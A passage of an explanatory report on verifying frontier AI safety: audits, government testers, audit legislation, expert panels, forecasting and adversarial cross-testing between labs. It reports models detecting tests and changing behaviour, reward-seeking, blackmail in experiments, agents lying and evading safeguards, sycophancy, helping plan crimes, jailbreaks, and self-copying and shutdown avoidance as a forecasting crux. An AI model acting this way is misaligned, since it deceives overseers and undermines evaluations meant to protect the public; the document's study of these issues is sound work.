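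An audit ends with the auditor's **opinion**. Brundage and colleagues give a sample from a short audit, in which the auditor reports that in three weeks of querying a system "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The system might still assist with familiar attacks, or with new ones some of the time, and someone with longer or deeper access might find more. A newspaper report that the model was safe from hackers would omit these limits. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to list the context a report should give to help readers interpret such findings: who the auditor was, what they covered, their methods, their access and resources, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result.

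Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. Directors, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information.

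Follow-up matters more in an AI audit than in a financial audit, which covers a year that is already over. The week after an auditor approves a model, its developer can connect it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit opinion to state what would make it lapse. Under their proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously check for changes in behaviour or settings.

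### Levels of assurance

An "audit" could be anything from three weeks of queries to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that a brief audit isn't mistaken for an extensive one. They call the cost estimates below highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they should catch | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
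| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries with safeguards on and off, some documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled prompting, any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, safety records, staff | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
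| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring, collusion | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They admit that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it.

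The higher levels cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the developer. The flagship product may be well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally. A model that looks harmless may become dangerous when someone links it to tools that let it act for hours on its own. A company may also protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call mistaking a part for the whole in this way an abstraction error.

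Apollo's work at OpenAI gives some idea of current practice. A team of six will spend four months there, with access to training records and researchers. In length and access, this looks closest to AAL-2, but it covers only subversion, so it could not support an opinion on how OpenAI handles biological risks or secures its weights, for example. The levels are also largely untested. The column on what auditors should catch describes what the designers expect, and there is not yet a long record of AI audits to compare it with.

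### The government testers

Governments have their own testers, who can combine technical skill with knowledge of security threats that no private auditor has. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The institute designs and runs tests for dangerous capabilities, probes companies' safeguards, and tells developers what it finds. It has published results and its testing software, which other evaluators can use.

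UK AISI needs companies' cooperation to test their models well. It wants enough time before a release to check its results and report back. It has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company will release, though nobody has settled how similar it must be. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, since a developer that recorded the questions could train its next model on the answers.

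Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and put more emphasis on standards and national security. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can examine open-weight models without an agreement, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

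Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things a company's staff have missed. However, both institutes need the developer's consent to see an unreleased closed model, and neither can order a company to fix it or withhold it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that outside checkers at most AI laboratories are similarly limited, since they can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". The British institute also does not issue safety certificates, because it considers the science too young.

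### Making audits compulsory

Private auditors also need the developer's consent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised theirs in September 2026 by signing an accord with President Trump that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

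*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that such arrangements do harm because evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that do not exist, and because they draw effort away from getting those regulations passed. The essay criticises Apollo's published strategy, which assumed that the law would require independent audits and action when the results were worrying. In Germany, boiler owners organised inspections first and the states adopted them later, which suggests that audits can come before the law. Legislators also find it easier to require audits if somebody already knows how to do them, though Apollo's strategy still depends on them eventually passing such a law.

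State legislators have taken different approaches to independent auditing. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have outsiders audit them. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. As an incentive, developers could have used a certificate in their defence if someone sued them over harm. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct. These approaches complement one another, because companies that must be audited can look for a lenient auditor if nobody supervises the auditors, and a register of auditors achieves little if no company has to hire from it.

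A federal law could override this experimentation. On 4 June 2026, members of Congress released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the larger one, followed on 23 July.

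The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require more of larger developers, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) names Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin as the bill's leading supporters and lists Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, so it could also affect the state audit laws if it passes.

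*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, one of them with outside-audit requirements, but none had reached the House floor. In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

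The idea of compulsory audits may well outlast the bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published in October. NIST would write safety standards, independent auditors would verify that developers met them before a release, and developers would have to give testers the access they needed. Members of both parties support some compulsory framework for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the law firm warns that the scope and timing are uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

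### When a test finds nothing

A law can compel a company to let auditors in, but if the auditors find no dangerous ability, that does not prove the model lacks one. Developers often use such results as evidence of safety anyway. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One is that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it shows no sign of in tests. The other is that evaluators will notice early signs of a dangerous capability before it arrives. If either premise is wrong, a company could release a dangerous model that had passed every test.

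Some models now also recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that they can then change their behaviour, which particularly weakens tests for deception. In July, Apollo's list of scheming research summarised a finding that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, but companies' production training was making models more inclined to seek rewards, that is, to do whatever they believed their grader wanted. This adds weight to METR's worry that better-behaved models may only be better at hiding problems.

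Positive results can mislead too. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised many tests of whether models scheme because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Anthropic's researchers, for instance, had made models blackmail a fictional user, but only after repeatedly closing off their other options. This showed what a model could do without those options, but many headlines left out how much effort the researchers had put into removing them. José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge University, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Transformer that AI evaluation was "in disarray".

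Auditors could establish useful facts even if nobody ever devised a perfect test for deception. With access to the records, they can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether managers followed their own release rules. Many of the claims that supporters of auditing want to check are of this kind, rather than claims that a model lacks some capability.

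When auditors test a claim that a danger is absent, they can also check whether their tests would detect that danger. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, describes two ways to do this. Researchers can measure whether the model is capable of fooling the test. They can also train a similar model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the test catches the misbehavior, much as a laboratory runs a sample it knows to be contaminated. Redwood argues, however, that neither method yet gives strong support to developers' claims. A test that catches a planted fault may still miss one that arose on its own during training.

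Deeper access should help, as Casper and colleagues argued. But Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models that detect tests. The paper compares six oversight systems using one person's ratings and presents the patterns it finds as hypotheses, so it gives a reason for caution rather than proof that auditors will fail.

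Auditors can at least write down what a reassuring result depends on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, such as that they have thought of every serious threat, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They believe developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and would halt development in those cases. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors publish a limited opinion, state its limits, and work towards higher levels of assurance. Both accept that a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety, but they disagree about whether a developer should be free to continue when no one has better evidence.

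## The case for expert panels and scored forecasts

An auditor's opinion covers one company's claims, and often only one kind of risk. Anyone deciding how worried to be about AI has to combine many such opinions with benchmark scores, incident reports, laboratory studies and forecasts. No single test settles the question, and each side of an argument can cite the studies that support it. Advocates of expert panels want a recognised group of specialists to read all the evidence, draw an overall conclusion, and state how sure they are.

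A lay person willing to defer to experts doesn't know whom to believe when two of them disagree. A panel can tell that person whether experts in the field are divided or nearly all side with one of the two. If the panel's members come from many countries and employers, one company's interests are less likely to decide the answer. Because the members have to agree on a text, none of them can easily ignore awkward evidence that a colleague insists on.

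### How the IPCC works

The usual model for an expert panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that published its first assessment in 1990. Its authors read and assess what other scientists have published, and the IPCC does no climate research of its own.

The secretariat first invites governments and other organisations to nominate authors. Hicks and Ward explain that the scientists who lead each working group choose from the nominees and can add experts known for their published work. The authors are volunteers. *Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how the IPCC picks and treats its authors, finds that they reflect wider inequalities between countries in wealth and scientific standing.

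Drafts then go through several rounds of comment, first from outside experts and then from experts and governments together. The IPCC (2024) requires authors to reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts and later publishes the replies, so there is a public record of the objections that authors rejected. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who do not write any of it. The IPCC's guidance on authors' roles (2024) makes these editors responsible for ensuring that the text reflects genuine controversies.

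Authors also have to use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate the probability of a result, they use terms with set meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%.

Finally, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report without editing it line by line, so a reader who distrusts the summary can check it against the full report. The IPCC (2024) describes approval as a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it, and says the process underpins the report's authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it harder to dismiss the findings later.

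But governments can also use the session to weaken the findings. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the latest synthesis report, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that softened it. *Politics of Approval* traces the influence back to the choice of outline and authors. It also notes that the final draft sometimes reaches delegates only an hour before the session opens.

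### Two panels on AI

Two international assessments of AI borrow from this model, and neither gives governments a line-by-line vote. Britain commissioned the first after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the members of another group, which advised Bengio on the draft.

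These nominees gave "technical feedback only". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) said when announcing the report that the independent experts collectively had full discretion over its content. A government's nominee could therefore object to a finding but not block it. The UK government has a closer connection to the work, because the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. The institute tests frontier models, so its staff support a report that has to assess how well such testing works.

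The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three-year terms, drawing them from every region and several disciplines. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. This schedule left little time for anything like the IPCC's review rounds, and the panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

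Panel members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel also names its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report still leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They are right about demonstrating it, because the published list gives members' names and countries but not their employers, so readers cannot use it to see who has ties to an AI company. The promise also does little about a member who already shares an employer's view.

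The panel says its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel therefore doesn't have to cut every point that one member dislikes, but the disclaimer doesn't list who disagreed with what. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the panel's report and add notes to it, which would have made political objections visible without giving anyone a veto.

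The two AI assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims about evidence, including those on outside testing and the danger of waiting too long, so agreement between the two on these points does not amount to two separate findings.

### Evidence that arrives too late

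The UN panel finds that AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. It says that without the standardised, independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel says the institutions that could provide such assessment are still at an early stage, and warns that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to examine the most capable models.

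The panel has the same problem. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it has to work from what companies and evaluators release. If a developer withholds a bad result, the panel's 40 scientists will miss it too. An expert panel can weigh evidence better than a single reader can, but it depends on publication and audits for that evidence.

It also needs time, and the panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can make important decisions now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk being too late to intervene. An assessment can also go out of date quickly. The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, but METR's January figure, measured from 2024, was already about three months.

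The panel lists several subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI raises the risk that private groups will make biological weapons. This is useful to a policymaker, who might otherwise hear only from people who are certain. The panel is vaguer about the largest risks. It warns in its summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no likelihood, so nobody could ever show the warning to be wrong.

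### Scoring the experts

Experts who give a probability and a date can be wrong in public. The most common way to score them is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For each question, the scorer subtracts the outcome from the forecast and squares the difference, and then averages the results:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily, and forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe.

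In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about the future of AI and other risks. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These forecasts produce the following scores.

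| Forecast | Score, since AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts, 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Undecided, 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did far worse than a coin toss would have. But one question proves little, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall.

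The institute now runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced as a three-year project. Computer scientists, people from industry and policy researchers answer a new set of questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. They also explain their answers, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

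In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for a long time, but some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be scored. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that both groups had underestimated progress on earlier benchmarks. For example, models did much better than the panel had expected on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

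Forecasters sometimes come close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a separate survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI attributed this partly to respondents reasoning from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. A policymaker who relied on that survey would have been well informed about most of the abilities it covered but would have underestimated hacking, the one most useful to an attacker.

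The public can also check how a panel reports its forecasts. The expert panel's first report described some results as the chance that AI would progress slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. They were actually forecasts of the share of panellists who would later say that each scenario best matched events. Readers spotted the mistake, the blogger titotal published an analysis of it, and the institute corrected both the report and the post that introduced the panel.

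### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe

Some forecasts go much further and estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using these numbers in policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, starts from the idea that a government has to justify restrictions to the people who lose out from them. If it banned the release of open-weight models, for example, it would have to give the affected companies and users a better reason than somebody's hunch.

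Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

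Weather and election forecasters can answer this sort of objection by pointing to their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record shows almost nothing about how well someone forecasts very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their scores would still be almost identical, because their forecasts differ only on the few questions where the true chance is under 1%, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic scoring rule, for a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher.

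Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen far outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament of that size would be big but possible. The first objection would remain, since skill at judging a thousand unlikely elections, epidemics and bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

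The essay also gives reasons to suspect that estimates run high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and worry about extinction is common among forecasters. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on someone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more weight on superforecasters than on AI experts. The later finding that the two groups did about equally well on short-term questions weakens the case for that preference, though it provides little evidence about their forecasts of extinction.

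Molly Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) defends putting probabilities on risks. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. She points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. She also thinks a probability is most useful when it changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspaper commentary over the same weeks gave readers no comparable way to follow the growing danger.

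One of her examples uses numbers that contradict each other. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Even if catastrophe could only follow such an attack, the first two figures would allow a rise to at most one in 10,000. Readers can catch the mistake only because she gave numbers, which supports her argument that numbers make people's reasoning easier to check.

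Other critics think the essay breaks its own rule. It says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The objection is fair, because not knowing how large the risk is doesn't show that it is small, or that leaving AI unrestricted is the safe choice. Another commenter pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that policymakers need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, but a single probability of doom already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do.

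*Planned Obsolescence*, a newsletter by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, offered a more sympathetic reply in 2026. It compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Such rules are slow, but without them governments might ban vaccines because of a bad theory. The essay warns that AI may leave far less time than climate change did, when the IPCC's first assessment came 94 years after Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Still, it expresses hope that researchers can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, because AI agents have already lied, cheated and got round safeguards in thousands of cases that anyone can study.

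Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of measurable milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, and agree that a good record on some milestones is a reason to trust a forecaster on others. Hickman would also use that record to judge whose view of AI is right, including on catastrophe. More forecasting alone may not bring sceptics and worried experts closer together. Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The institute later brought the two groups together to find out why, and traced much of their disagreement to differences in worldview.

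## The case for open dispute

Supporters of open dispute think people test evidence harder when they want it to fail. An opponent will look for the bad result that a developer left out, because finding it would help them win. Unlike the members of an expert panel, an opponent doesn't have to agree on a text with anyone. They also don't have to stay on good terms with the developer, whereas an outside auditor usually needs the company's permission to come in.

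Hardwig expected peers to expose a biased expert, but peers need a reason to spend months checking someone else's data. Rivals and people who have been harmed have a reason, as the Cohere researchers did when they examined Chatbot Arena.

They could do this because most of the votes were public. When the evidence is in a company's files, an opponent also needs the power to demand it. Parties to an American lawsuit can obtain each other's documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. A witness has to respond to the other side's questions, whereas a developer writing a system card chooses which questions to answer. Even people who can't follow the technical evidence may notice when a witness keeps avoiding a simple question.

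### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted scientists to argue in this way about the facts behind public policy. He put the idea to Congress and then published it in the journal *Science* in 1967. Scientists had great influence in Washington at the time but often disagreed. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk, a political theorist, explains that Kantrowitz wanted to settle these disagreements and end the public's confusion.

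He thought the facts behind a decision should be judged first, separately from the politics. The people judging them should not also argue for a side, and they should publish their findings. In 1976 a task force advising President Ford turned these principles into a procedure for a trial run. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, describes the procedure as a way to help decision-makers when experts disagree about the facts and how to interpret them.

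Under this procedure, an expert advocate for each side lists the factual statements on which that side's case depends, and the opposing advocate accepts or challenges each one. The advocates then argue about the challenged statements in public and cross-examine each other, while a neutral referee keeps order. A panel of scientists with no stake in the issue judges the dispute and publishes findings on what is known and what is not, but does not recommend a policy.

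Suppose such a court had examined OpenAI's claim that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's advocate would have had to say how long the testers tried and with what tools. The opponent could have asked about the runs that came closest to success. The judges might have found that the model failed under those conditions and that nobody knew how it would do with better tools. Someone else would still have had to decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

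No government ever set up a science court. The idea had support at the highest levels of government but had stalled by 1978 without a full-scale test. Minnesota's governor tried to arrange a science court over a high-voltage power line, but the farmers who opposed the line and the utilities building it could not agree on terms. By 1993, *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a set of papers on the subject, acknowledged that society had "largely rejected" the idea. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, published in the same issue, Kantrowitz (1993) still defended his aims and recounted his efforts to get a public trial.

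Some critics thought the proposal naive, and others thought it authoritarian because the public might treat the judges' findings as official truth. *The Proposed “Science Court”*, a law review article from 1977, defended Kantrowitz's model and answered that a finding would stand only until new evidence appeared. That is a reasonable rule for the judges, but newspapers and politicians might keep quoting a finding long after the evidence had changed.

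Pamuk objects to separating facts from values. She argues that people can't sensibly debate the science without knowing what decision it is for, and she considers a court run by scientists elitist. In her version, citizens would serve as the jury.

METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon show why the separation is difficult. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A manager choosing a model for honest work would want the lower figure, while someone worried about what the model could do by breaking rules might care more about the higher one. Scientist judges could usefully publish both figures, with the assumption behind each, and avoid choosing between them. But if the law restricted models with horizons above 100 hours, the judges could not say whether Sol was over the limit without deciding what the limit was meant to prevent.

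### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, without judges, to find out what evidence would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute held one in April and May 2023 and reported it the following year in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It followed up the 2022 tournament, in which four months of discussion had changed few minds, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

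This time the institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had 11 specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

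The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind. A good crux was one that would be resolved by 2030 and greatly change a participant's estimate for 2100. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
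| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap in the forecasts for 2100 shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. But many participants said the arguments were not the reason they changed their forecasts. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

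The two groups agreed on more than that figure suggests. Both expected very capable AI this century and thought there was a substantial chance it would eventually go badly. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

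One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found the theory unconvincing but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' median members by only about 1.2 points.

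The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. One reader of its post objected that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sample was also small and hand-picked, so it gives a poor estimate of what experts in general believe.

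The exercise is therefore evidence against the idea that argument alone will bring the two camps together. We can learn much less from it about whether opponents can expose bad evidence, because neither group was hiding any. If people dispute what a company's model did last July, somebody may have a record that settles the question.

### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to find faults in the other's models. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company switched off some of its external filters so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. They published the results together on 27 August.

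Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models for Anthropic. They used a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to invent difficult situations and hold thousands of long conversations with the OpenAI models. Another copy of Claude scored the answers, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. People also read some of the conversations.

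Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were often willing to help simulated users plan violent crimes or make drugs. A direct request was usually enough, though the researchers had given the models instructions that encouraged compliance. Every model except OpenAI's o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when it should not. They judged that o3 and the smaller o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. This judgment is more convincing from a competitor than it would be from OpenAI.

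OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they stated few falsehoods but were less useful. OpenAI's automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and after correcting for them, OpenAI found the Claude models about level with o3.

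Neither company claimed to have made an exact comparison. OpenAI's staff had written some of the prompts to defeat OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have had an advantage on those prompts. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools, and they could not use tests that required a model's private reasoning. The results also came from artificial situations with some safeguards removed, so they do not show how often customers would see the same behaviour.

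The exchange was also less adversarial than a court case. Anthropic and OpenAI took part voluntarily, chose the models, and showed each other the results before publication. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) covered the exchange, after which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use. The results were more credible than if each company had published them about itself. But a company with something serious to hide could have declined to take part, and its rival could not have forced it to.

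### What a state can demand

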